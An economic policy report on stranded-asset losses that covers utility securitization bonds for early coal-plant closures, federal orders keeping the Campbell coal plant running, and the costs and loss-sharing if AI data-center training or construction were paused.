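Investors' broken commitments do not show that the potential loss has shrunk. A company that keeps an oil field despite a climate pledge still bears the risk, which a sale would only have passed to the buyer. Delay may increase the eventual loss by giving companies time to build more.

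### Can announcing a limit speed up extraction?

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that owners who expect strict policies later will sell more fuel now, an effect he called the "green paradox". Suppose a producer can earn $30 on a barrel today or $40 by waiting five years. At a 5 percent discount rate, the later sale is worth about $31 today, so the producer waits. A one-in-ten chance of a ban before then lowers that to about $28, so the producer sells now. When many owners do this, the price falls and people burn more fuel before the policy takes effect.

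The stranding models assume something similar. In Semieniuk and Holden's estimate, low-cost producers earn a windfall in the first year by expanding their market share. Evidence from real announcements suggests the effect is small. Corrado Di Maria and colleagues studied the years between the announcement of America's Acid Rain Program and its start. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but power plants did not burn more of the high-sulfur coal that the program would penalize most. Derek Lemoine estimated that expectations of a US climate bill that failed in 2010 raised emissions by about 12 million tons, less than three hours of global fossil emissions at the 2026 rate.

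An announced limit encourages owners to use existing capacity faster, but the effect is probably small because a new mine or oil field takes years to open, and an owner who expects a ban has little reason to pay for one. The outcome could be different if the rule exempted projects already under construction, since builders would then have a reason to start before the deadline.

### Applying the method to another halt

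To estimate the losses from any other halt, analysts would need a known limit, a register of assets, and a forecast of what those assets would have earned without the halt. For climate policy, the carbon budget limits how much fuel the world can burn, and the field database lists each field's reserves, costs and owners, so analysts can model which fields would lose their profits.

For AI data centers, the terms of the pause would set the limit. The register would need to list each site's equipment, customers and possible other uses. It should also include loans, leases and guarantees. Semieniuk and Holden traced losses mainly through shareholdings, but the lenders who accepted mining computers as collateral lost heavily without owning any shares.

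## How do bonds repaid by customers finance early coal closures?

When climate policy cuts the value of an oil field, its owners normally absorb the loss. But a regulated utility that closes a coal plant early can often charge its customers for the investment it has not yet recovered, as many utilities did with cancelled reactors. If the charge includes a return on that investment, customers keep paying the utility a profit on a plant that no longer runs. Several American states let utilities reduce this cost through securitization, which refinances the unrecovered investment with low-interest bonds that customers repay.

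### How the bonds work

The details vary by state. The Michigan Public Service Commission (2020) set out its state's procedure in an order for the utility Consumers Energy:

1. The legislature authorizes the bonds. Michigan did so in 2000, on condition that customers pay less in present value than they would under ordinary regulation.
2. The utility asks the state commission for a financing order. The commission has 90 days to decide and must approve an application that meets the law's tests. Afterwards only the utility can ask it to reconsider, and courts can review only whether the order is lawful.
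3. The utility creates a separate company and sells it the right to collect a charge from customers. The company raises the money by issuing bonds.
4. The utility uses the money to repay some of its own lenders and shareholders, and it removes the plant from its rate base.
5. Customers pay the charge with their electricity bills, even if they later switch to another supplier.
6. At least once a year, the commission adjusts the charge so that it brings in enough to pay bondholders on time. This adjustment is known as a true-up.

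For example, Consumers Energy needed $115.9 million for bond payments and fees in the year from October 2025. It had collected $3.8 million more than it needed in the previous period, so the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025) set the new charge to raise $112.1 million. Households pay about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.40 a month for a home using 600 kilowatt-hours.

Such bonds can earn the top credit rating, AAA, which Fichera (2024) attributes to several protections. The commission cannot revoke its order, and the state pledges not to interfere with bondholders' right to payment. The separate company keeps the charge out of reach of the utility's creditors if the utility goes bankrupt. All customers are jointly liable, so if some stop paying, the next true-up raises the charge for everyone else by as much as necessary. By contrast, the utilities behind Washington's Projects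 4 and 5 had promised to cover for one another only up to a limit.

### How much do customers save?

Suppose a utility closes a coal plant with $500 million of unrecovered cost and ten years left to collect it. Under ordinary regulation customers also pay a return, here 7.4 percent, the pre-tax cost of capital that Consumers used in its 2020 application. Suppose bonds would cost 5 percent. If customers pay the same amount every year, that amount is

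Annual payment = balance × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where r is the interest rate or return and n is the number of years.

| | Ordinary regulation, 10 years | Bonds, 10 years | Bonds, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | $72.5 million | $64.8 million | $40.1 million |
| Total payments | $725 million | $648 million | $802 million |
| Present value at 7.4 percent | $500 million | $447 million | $412 million |
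| Present value at 5 percent | $560 million | $500 million | $500 million |

The 20-year bonds cut the annual payment by $32.4 million, but only $7.8 million of that comes from the lower interest rate, and the other $24.6 million comes from spreading repayment over more years. Customers would still owe $40.1 million a year in the second decade, when they would owe nothing under ordinary regulation.

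Whether the delay benefits customers depends on the discount rate. At 5 percent, customers save $60 million with either set of bonds. At 7.4 percent, they save $53 million with the ten-year bonds and $88 million with the 20-year ones. Consumers Energy used 7.4 percent to show that its bonds met Michigan's test. Discounting at that rate makes longer bonds look better than shorter ones even when the interest rate is the same.

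Customers also pay down the principal on long bonds slowly. Oklahoma's *Securitization Reports* lists a $762 million utility bond, unrelated to coal closures, at 4.947 percent interest. By August 2025, customers had paid about $151 million but still had $718 million of principal to repay over the next 27 years.

### From market reform to coal plants

States first used these bonds widely in the 1990s and early 2000s, when about 20 of them opened electricity generation to competition. Customers could now leave for a cheaper supplier, so utilities needed a charge that customers would still owe after switching. Utilities used the bonds extensively for power plants that had become uneconomic, including expensive reactors, according to Energy Innovation (2020), a climate policy think tank. The Michigan Public Service Commission approved its first such bonds for Consumers in October 2000 (*Opinion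 and Order*, 2000).

Michigan later applied the same law to coal. In 2013 it authorized up to $389.6 million for the early closure and demolition of ten generating units, most of them coal-fired, according to a separate order by the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025). In 2020 it approved up to $688.3 million for two units at Consumers' Karn plant, which closed in 2023. Daily Energy Insider's *Michigan PSC approves low-interest securitization bonds for Consumers Energy* splits the 2020 amount into $677.7 million of unrecovered plant cost and $10.6 million of other costs.

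Consumers Energy estimated that the Karn bonds would save customers $126 million. The company described this as an annual saving in its application, but its witness's testimony shows that it was the total present value over the life of the bonds. The estimate implies an interest rate of roughly 2 percent, and rates rose sharply before the plant closed. The interest payments in the 2025 true-up imply a rate of about 5.5 percent. At that rate, the same method gives a saving of only about $50 million on $688 million borrowed for eight years, before the cost of issuing the bonds.

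### When did San Juan's customers get their savings?

The Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM) received permission in April 2020 to issue up to $361 million of bonds for closing its San Juan coal plant. The plant shut for good on September 30, 2022, but PNM planned to wait until late 2023 to issue the bonds. In the meantime, it kept charging customers prices that still included the plant's costs.

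The state's attorney general argued in a *Motion for Declaratory Order* (2024) that this delay violated both the financing order and the law behind it. In June 2022, the commission had ordered PNM to give customers credits. PNM appealed the next day and won a stay, according to the attorney general's *Unopposed Joint Motion for Abeyance and Remand to Implement Settlement* (2023). Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group that took part in the case, explains in *PNM drops state Supreme Court appeal* that the stay let PNM keep charging until its 2023 rate case ended.

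In an August 2023 settlement, PNM agreed to credit customers $115 million over a year, or $9.28 a month for the average household. The money came from the company's earnings, according to The Journal's *Public Service Co. reaches settlement agreement in San Juan rate credits case*. PNM also promised further credits if the bonds' interest rate exceeded 5.5 percent (New Mexico Department of Justice, *$115M settlement with PNM approved by the Public Regulation Commission*). PNM presented the credits as an addition to the benefits of closing the plant (Grant County Beat, *PNM and parties reach unanimous settlement agreement for customer rate credits*), while the Albuquerque Journal's *PNM agrees to pay $115 million to customers* called them payback for charges that continued after the closure.

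The timing mattered more than the interest rate. On the ten-year terms in the example above, cheaper bonds would save customers about $5.6 million a year on $361 million, a small fraction of the $115 million credit. Consumers Energy avoided the timing problem at Karn by proposing a bill credit that would last until regulators next reset the utility's prices. But Michigan's law lets the utility choose whether to issue bonds, and Consumers Energy never issued the bonds the commission approved in 2017.

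### Should customers pay for closed plants?

Critics object that the bonds give shareholders their money back on a bad investment. Consumers' own director of corporate finance testified that in a competitive market, the company could not recover the cost of the Karn units once they stopped running. A regulator could also refuse recovery, or allow it without a return, as many did for cancelled reactors. Without a return, customers in the example would pay $50 million a year for ten years, nearly $15 million a year less than with ten-year bonds.

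Supporters can reply that customers used power from these coal plants for years, whereas the cancelled reactors never ran. A utility that expects a loss from closing a plant also has a reason to keep it open, even when replacing it would be cheaper. And shareholders do lose the return they were earning on the money they get back. The North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality's *Securitization Fact Sheet* (2020) suggests that utilities can make up for this by investing in renewable power or storage. Customers would pay a return on that investment, so their bills may fall by less than the bonds save.

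The case for the bonds is therefore good if regulators would otherwise allow full recovery with a return, and much weaker if they would make shareholders bear part of the loss. Full recovery is a realistic alternative. For Consumers' Campbell coal plant, regulators agreed to let the company recover the remaining cost without bonds, plus a 9 percent return on equity, according to its parent, CMS Energy (2026).

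Another objection is that people who move to the area years later will pay for a plant that never served them. They might have paid under ordinary regulation too, and they may benefit from cheaper replacement power. But the objection is stronger for longer bonds. Consumers Energy planned to repay the Karn bonds in eight years, while Oklahoma's customers will be paying into the 2050s.

Repaying investors also does not help people who lose their jobs or towns that relied on the plant's taxes. RMI, a clean energy research group, recommends combining refinancing with new investment and separate help for workers and communities. According to North Carolina's fact sheet, bonds could raise some of this money, but only if the law allows it. Michigan's law requires utilities to spend the proceeds on refinancing or retiring debt and equity. In New Mexico, developers replaced San Juan's power with solar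 and battery projects built in the affected community to restore its property tax base, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *PRC Approves Settlement Requiring PNM To Provide $115 Million In Credits*.

### Who pays when the government stops a plant from closing?

Consumers planned to close Campbell on May 31, 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO, had approved the plan, and the company had bought a gas plant to help replace Campbell. Eight days before the planned closure, the US Department of Energy ordered that Campbell stay available for 90 days, citing an emergency shortage of power in the Midwest. The department has renewed the order repeatedly and issued similar ones for other plants, including several in Indiana (Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Keep Indiana Coal Plants Operating* (2026)).

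By the end of June 2026, complying with the orders had cost Consumers $259 million after $239 million in market revenue. Campbell's revenue covered less than half the cost of keeping it available. By November, the company's spending had passed $300 million (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

The federal government did not offer to pay. In its *Order on Complaint* (2025), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) divided the cost of keeping Campbell open among electricity suppliers across MISO's northern and central regions, because the emergency order had described a shortage there. Michigan's commission supported this, arguing that Consumers' customers were already paying for the plants meant to replace Campbell. Great River Energy, a power cooperative, objected that its customers lived hundreds of miles away and had enough power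 for the summer. Wisconsin's customers alone faced an estimated $117 million over several years, according to *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open* (Kiefer, 2026).

In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the first order, holding that the Department of Energy may use this power only when a serious shortage requires immediate action by the federal government instead of the states (D.C. Circuit, *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026)). Two months later the department issued a seventh order, which keeps Campbell available until February 12, 2027 (Planet Detroit, *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026)).

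The ruling leaves it unclear who will pay. FERC had approved a way to divide the costs but had not approved the amounts, and it had left open whether customers would get refunds if the order proved unlawful. Consumers Energy has asked to recover $42 million for the first order alone. If it cannot, its shareholders may have to bear a cost that the government imposed.

The Department of Energy argues in *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) that such orders keep reliable power available and reduce energy costs. Howland found in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?* (2026) that some of the plants had run when the grid was under strain and may have made it more reliable. Howland also reports a Sierra Club estimate that all the orders together cost about $550 million a year. Campbell's losses make the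 claim of lower costs hard to believe, though market revenue may not reflect the full value of preventing a blackout.

### Customers who cannot leave

Securitization works only if enough customers have to keep paying. If electricity sales fall by 20 percent, the charge per kilowatt-hour must rise by 25 percent to raise the same amount, which gives the remaining customers more reason to try to avoid it. Michigan lets customers who generate their own power avoid the Karn charge. Hemlock Semiconductor, a large industrial customer, argued in *Hemlock Semiconductor Operations, LLC v. Michigan Public Service Commission* that its long-term contract exempted it too. The 2025 charges still assigned $5.3 million to customers on that type of contract.

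The state must also be willing to pledge that it won't block repayment later. Pennsylvania's legislature barred Duquesne from recovering the cost of its cancelled reactors after the company had spent the money, and investors would demand more interest if they feared the same treatment. New Mexico's supreme court rejected constitutional challenges to the state's bond law before PNM issued any San Juan bonds. Investors in Washington's reactors, by contrast, had already bought their bonds when they learned that the contracts behind them were void. A state could make the same pledge to the owner of idle AI chips, but that owner would have no captive customers to charge.

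## How much value would AI data centers lose in a pause?

How much value AI data centers would lose depends on what a pause bans. AI companies use them both to train new models and to run finished ones for paying customers. Training a leading model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. If a pause banned only training, companies could still serve their customers, but a complete shutdown would stop both uses.

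### Four kinds of pause

**A stop to training** would prevent companies from developing more capable models but let them keep selling existing ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a simple version in which companies must spend all their computing on outside customers. Any chips customers did not want would sit idle. A looser version reserves at least 70 percent of computing for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving up to 5 percent for improving models.

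Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He instead proposes a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The company could still sell the model, and its researchers could keep using older ones, so the rule need not idle any chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

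Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. It has also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay does not affect the models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), which suggests that investors did not panic, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

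In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It does not ask for a halt. IFP, a think tank, suggests that if such research crosses a danger threshold, policy should encourage companies to move computing power from that research to other work, such as serving customers.

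**A stop to construction** would leave existing data centers running. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, for example, would ban new data centers and expansions of existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

**A limit on chip use** would restrict what existing data centers may do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A one-gigawatt site filled with H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, could perform that many in about ten minutes at full speed. Large sites would therefore depend almost entirely on running existing models, which the treaty would allow. Owners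 would have to keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

**A complete shutdown** would also stop customer use. None of these proposals calls for one, but it sets an upper limit on the loss.

### What a gigawatt costs

Companies measure a data center's size by the electricity it uses. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a site whose computers can draw one gigawatt costs $38 billion. Chips, servers and networking cost $26 billion, and land, buildings, cooling and power infrastructure cost the other $12 billion. Estimates for a site that can draw one gigawatt in total are lower, typically $30 billion, because some of that power goes to uses such as cooling instead of the computers.

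The manufacturer Foxconn estimates a higher cost of up to $47 billion for a site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That site would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for all the racks. In both estimates, computing equipment makes up a little over two-thirds of the cost.

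The parts age very differently:

| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Useful life | Value to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Part of the $12 billion | Indefinite | Open to many uses |
| Power connection | Part of the $12 billion | 12 to 15 years or more | High where grid power is scarce |
| Building and cooling | Part of the $12 billion | 12 to 15 years | Mainly for other computing, perhaps after a refit |
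| Chips, servers and networking | $26 billion | 5 to 6 years | Movable, but newer models compete with them |

The lives in years are approximate, calculated from the annual capital charges in Epoch AI's cost model on the assumption that capital costs 8 to 10 percent a year. Epoch AI based its server lives partly on the depreciation periods that large cloud companies disclose. It estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That figure would be $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

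Switching the computers off would save the owner little compared with the cost of owning them, because electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI's assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives $1.3 billion, mainly because it uses a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of Epoch's 8.3 cents.

### How fast do AI chips lose value?

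AI chips are improving quickly. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in early tests on one AI model, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt and 5 times as much per dollar as the GB200, the Nvidia system in Epoch AI's cost model. If buyers could get as many Vera Rubins as they wanted, the price of work done on a GB200 would have to fall by about 80 percent to compete.

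Rental prices have not behaved that way, because customers cannot get enough chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40 percent. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that cloud companies advertise:

| Chips released | Median hourly rent, October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
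| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The increase for the newest group comes partly from the addition of chips that were not yet on the market in October 2024. The other two rows are more useful, and show that chips three to six years old rent for slightly more than they did two years ago, while the oldest rent for 40 percent less.

Advertised prices also exceed what customers pay. In October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The electricity to run an H100 costs less than 15 cents an hour at Epoch AI's price, so rent would have to fall by about 95 percent from $2.74 before the owner did better by switching it off. The graphics cards that had mined Ethereum stopped earning enough to cover their electricity on the day mining ended.

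### What would it cost to leave a site idle?

Suppose a government shuts down a new one-gigawatt site that cost $38 billion. The owner writes off the computing equipment evenly over five years, so the equipment loses about 5 percent of its original value in 90 idle days, 20 percent in a year and 60 percent in three years. In the table, everything else loses its value over 15 years, which slightly overstates the loss because land does not wear out. The table also includes 8 percent interest on the remaining value and an assumed $200 million a year for reserved power, about a third of the normal bill.

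| Cost of idling | 90 days | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $1.3 billion | $5.2 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Land, building, cooling and power works | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Interest | $0.7 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Reserved power | $0.05 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.3 billion** | **$9.0 billion** | **$25.6 billion** |
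| Total if customers still use 60 percent of the site | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Total if customers still use 90 percent | $0.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.6 billion |

A one-year shutdown would therefore cost about a quarter of the original investment. If the site had used 60 percent of its chips for customers and 40 percent for training, a ban on training alone would cost at most $3.6 billion a year. If customers took three-quarters of the freed chips, the cost would fall to $0.9 billion a year.

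These figures spread the purchase price over time, but they do not measure what the chips could have earned, which may be much more in a shortage. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. An H100 rented out for 71 percent of the year at $2.74 an hour would earn about $17,000, or $16,000 after electricity. A year of idleness would then cost the owner more than half the chip's price. In the table, an idle year costs only 35 percent of the price of the computing equipment, even with interest and the building included.

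A halt during construction is cheaper. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (2025) divides a data center's life into building, equipping and operating. If construction stopped just before the owner bought the chips, the owner would have $12 billion tied up instead of $38 billion. On the same assumptions, waiting a year would cost about $1.9 billion. If the owner had already ordered the chips, it could send them to another site with spare power, though such sites are scarce.

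### Would customers use the freed chips?

At the start of a pause, customer demand would probably be high enough to keep training chips in use. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that Anthropic had imposed stricter usage limits and suffered more outages because it lacked computing power, and that some business customers had moved to competitors. A company this short of computing power could switch training chips to serving customers almost immediately.

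The freed chips could still push prices down. Suppose AI companies used 60 percent of their computing to serve customers, and a pause then required them to use all of it that way. Customers would have two-thirds more computing available. If prices had to fall by 40 percent to sell it all, the industry's revenue would be the same as before.

A long pause might also weaken demand. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage partly to the popularity of new Anthropic products, which helped nearly triple the company's annualized revenue in one quarter, to over $25 billion. Another cause was money AI companies had raised from investors, who may have less reason to invest if better models are years away. But businesses are still learning to use existing models, and a pause would give them time to find more uses. Current rents are therefore a good guide to what data centers would lose in a 90-day halt,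 but not in a three-year one.

### How good are the comparisons?

| | Nuclear plant | Optical fiber | Mining computer | AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | 60 to 80 years | Leases often ran for 20 years | A few years | 5 to 6 years for chips, longer for the site |
| Other uses | Almost none | Any data traffic | Few for ASICs, many for graphics cards | Many for the site; for chips, mostly other AI work |
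| Obsolescence | Slow | Slow for conduits, fast for electronics | Fast | Fast for chips, slow for land and power |
| Restarting after a long halt | Slow and uncertain | Fairly easy | Easy where mining is legal and pays | Easy, but perhaps only with new chips |

A one-gigawatt data center costs more than the two new nuclear reactors at Vogtle did, although the reactors can generate about twice as much power as the data center's computers use. A reactor earns nothing until it is finished, so the owners of an unfinished nuclear plant in South Carolina had nothing to sell when they stopped construction at 64 percent complete. Data centers open in stages, which means an owner can stop building the second half of a site and keep selling computing capacity from the first.

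A paused data center loses value faster than a paused reactor. An AI chip loses most of its useful life if it sits idle for three years, while a well-preserved reactor that starts three years late may still run for 60 years. But the data center's owner can restart it more easily, since the chips need no new safety license and few construction workers. Construction can pause as well. Epoch AI found that Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and treated this as a delay, not a cancellation.

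Dark fiber is cable that has been laid but not connected to the electronics needed to use it. Idle GPUs are a poor equivalent, because their owner has already paid for the electronics, and newer chips can overtake them while the owner waits for demand to grow. A finished building with a power connection but no chips is much closer, since its owner can wait and then install the best chips available.

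Carriers had too few customers, whereas AI companies are short of chips and rents for several-year-old models have risen. People usually cite this difference to argue that AI chips are not idle, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks the industry has already overbuilt. But strong demand makes a compulsory shutdown more expensive, because the owner gives up more rent. The chips also age at the same rate whether their owner lacks customers or a government forbids it to serve them.

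Cryptocurrency-mining computers are the best comparison for the chips themselves. China's miners kept much of their machines' value by moving them abroad, and owners of AI chips could try the same if only one country paused. Scher and colleagues propose export controls and a system for locating existing chips to counter this.

If every country paused, AI chips would need another use, as mining chips did after Ethereum switched to proof of stake. Under a ban on training, running existing models would be an excellent alternative. Under a complete shutdown, an AI chip might be worth little more than an Ethereum ASIC after the switch, unless owners expected the shutdown to end soon.

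### When a pause makes old chips worth more

Chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive. A pause that also slowed the supply of new chips would remove some of the competition existing chips face, much as China's ban on Bitcoin mining raised the income of miners elsewhere.

Suppose a chip earns $10,000 in its first year, and newer chips then cut its income by 30 percent a year. It lasts five years, and the owner discounts future income at 8 percent. Then suppose new chips stop arriving for two years, so the old chip's income starts to fall two years later than it otherwise would. The table shows what the chip is worth at the start of the pause.

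| | New chips keep arriving | No new chips for two years |
|---|---|---|
| The chip keeps serving customers | $23,300 | $34,300 |
| The chip sits idle for two years | $8,000 | $16,400 |

A chip that keeps working gains 47 percent from the freeze. An idle chip loses 30 percent of its original value, compared with 65 percent if new chips keep arriving. These figures assume that demand holds up and that no other country keeps building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. If that pace continued elsewhere during a one-year pause, the largest site would more than triple in capacity, and the idle chips would return to a much more competitive market.

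The moratorium bill would make existing sites more valuable by stopping anyone from building new ones. But if it let owners replace the equipment inside, old chips could lose value, because Vera Rubin chips could use the same scarce power more than five times as efficiently. Owners might then profit from replacing chips that still work.

Slowing the supply of new chips would shift losses to the companies that make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand its capacity, according to Scientific American. If orders stopped, some of its factories could become stranded assets, while chips already produced could rise in value.

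## Who would pay if AI data-center construction were halted?

If a government stopped work on a one-gigawatt data center just before its owner bought the chips, each year of waiting would cost about $1.9 billion. The owner would bear most of that at first, though its lenders could lose money too. Utilities may have built power lines and plants for the site, and their other customers could have to pay for those.

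### Losses inside the AI industry

Large technology companies pay for many data centers out of their profits, so their shareholders would take the first loss, and tax deductions would pass part of it on to federal taxpayers. But Woods (2026) points out in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?* that private lenders and leasing companies now finance a growing share of construction. The rent, interest and sales that developers, lenders and chip makers expect all depend on people eventually paying enough for AI services.

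Specialist data-center owners are more vulnerable than technology companies because they have few other businesses. One such owner, Nscale, signed a $45 billion computing contract with Anthropic in August 2026, and the two companies later discussed a second of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. If a halt prevents a site from being finished, its owner may still owe interest but have no computing to sell.

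Lenders could lose money in a halt. A subsidiary of IREN, a former Bitcoin miner, borrowed $3.6 billion to buy chips for a contract with Microsoft. If a halt ended that contract and the chips then sold for 60 percent of the debt, the lenders would lose $1.44 billion unless another company had guaranteed the loan.

Chip suppliers would lose orders, and some may also have guaranteed their customers' projects. DCD reported in November 2026 that Nvidia was in talks to backstop an Nscale campus for Anthropic. A backstop is generally a promise to pay if someone else does not. Lucent and Nortel took a similar risk when they lent money to telecom companies.

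### Building power lines for customers who may not come

Utilities plan decades ahead, but most of the surge in demand from AI data centers came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, as Utility Dive notes. A utility that waits to build until a data center is finished cannot supply it on time, but if it builds earlier, the data center may never open.

Central Ohio's electricity demand peaked at about 4,000 megawatts in 2023. The local utility, AEP Ohio, had agreed to connect another 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030, and developers had proposed a further 30,000, according to News From The States. If the agreed data centers were never built, other customers would be slow to use the spare capacity. American electricity use rose by 2 percent in 2024, which Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Managing Data Centers' Financial Risk* ranks among the larger increases of the past decade.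 At that rate, other customers in the region would take 35 years to need the extra 4,000 megawatts.

Who pays for unneeded capacity depends partly on how a state organizes its electricity market. Georgia Power owns both power plants and lines, and it recovers their cost from customers through its rate base. If it built a gas plant for data centers that never opened, the state commission would have to decide whether the investment was prudent and whether customers needed the plant. The company would have a better case than the owner of a cancelled reactor, since a finished gas plant can at least run. AEP Ohio owns lines, but other companies build the power plants and sell their output through a regional market.

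Utility shareholders could lose money even if regulators let the utility recover every dollar it spent, because share prices depend on expected growth. S&P Global quotes the bank Mizuho as warning that investors' new way of valuing utilities may stop working if construction delays or new laws cause utilities to miss their growth targets.

### How AEP Ohio's tariff works

A large-load tariff sets special terms for very large electricity customers so that they bear more of the risk. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission, PUCO (2025), ordered AEP Ohio to introduce one for data centers. It covers new or expanded projects above 25 megawatts, according to JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge*. The law firm Vorys describes its main terms:

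- The customer pays demand charges on up to 85 percent of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. The previous minimum was 65 percent.
- The contract lasts for a ramp-up period of up to four years and at least eight years after that.
- The customer must provide collateral unless it has credit ratings of at least A- and A3 and holds more than ten times the required amount in cash.
- A customer that leaves early can pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges, though not at every stage of the contract.

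Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* reports that after eight years customers can pay the exit fee to leave, and that payments during the ramp-up are based on 50 percent of the contracted load in the first year, then 65, 80 and 90 percent.

Suppose a data center contracts for 500 megawatts and the demand charge is $10 per kilowatt per month, or $60 million a year at full capacity. The 85 percent minimum is then $51 million a year. If the same minimum applies to each step of the ramp-up, the customer owes $145 million over the first four years and $408 million over the next eight, for a total of $553 million.

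Suppose also that the utility spent $400 million on lines and substations for the site and recovers that cost evenly over 40 years. The table shows what happens depending on when the data center stops using power.

| When it stops | What the customer still owes | Cost of the lines not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first year | $553 million over 12 years | $400 million |
| After 4 years | $408 million over 8 years | $360 million |
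| After 8 years, with the exit fee | $153 million immediately | $320 million |
| After 12 years | Nothing | $280 million |

The tariff protects other customers well for the first 12 years if the data center pays. At an 8 percent return, the lines would cost about $450 million over that time, leaving roughly $100 million of the data center's payments for the rest of the grid. The exit fee is less generous to the data center than it sounds, since leaving after eight years costs $153 million, compared with $204 million for staying until the end.

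### What the tariff leaves uncovered

The customer in the example can leave after 12 years, when the utility still has $280 million to recover. Another data center might want the connection, since sites with power are scarce. But in a long national pause, many sites could lose their customers at once, just as the owners of cancelled reactors all lost buyers for their equipment at the same time.

A customer could also go bankrupt. Suppose the data center's owner fails after four years, still owing the utility $408 million. The utility holds $100 million of collateral, so it has a claim for the other $308 million. If it recovered 35.7 cents on the dollar, as most WorldCom bondholders did, it would be $198 million short. If it recovered 5 cents, as at Global Crossing, it would be $293 million short. The utility would then probably ask its other customers to make up the difference.

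The collateral rules offer some protection when a rich company builds through a thinly funded subsidiary. Ohio's commission let a financial sponsor provide the collateral only if it also signed the contract, according to Utility Dive. The utility can then seek payment from the sponsor if the subsidiary fails. But a company with a high credit rating and enough cash provides no collateral, so the utility relies on that company staying financially healthy for 12 years.

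The tariff also does not cover the cost of power plants. Ohio belongs to a regional market that pays plants to be available when demand is high. According to an analysis quoted by Energy Central, conditions in that market are almost entirely due to actual and forecast demand from data centers. A forecast can therefore raise household bills even if the data centers behind it never open. The tariff also leaves a gap in paying for transmission lines farther from the site. A speaker quoted by S&P Global argued that the industry had not yet worked out how to charge data centers adequately for transmission.

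Some developers build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) warns that such plants could keep running long after their owners planned to switch to the grid. But if a halt strands one, the developer and its lenders bear the loss, because the plant has no captive customers to charge for it.

### How much capacity is at risk?

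*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned data centers, mainly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November 2026 elections. At $38 billion per gigawatt, building them all would cost about $7.3 trillion. That is not an estimate of losses, because developers have spent little on most of the planned sites and would never have built many of them.

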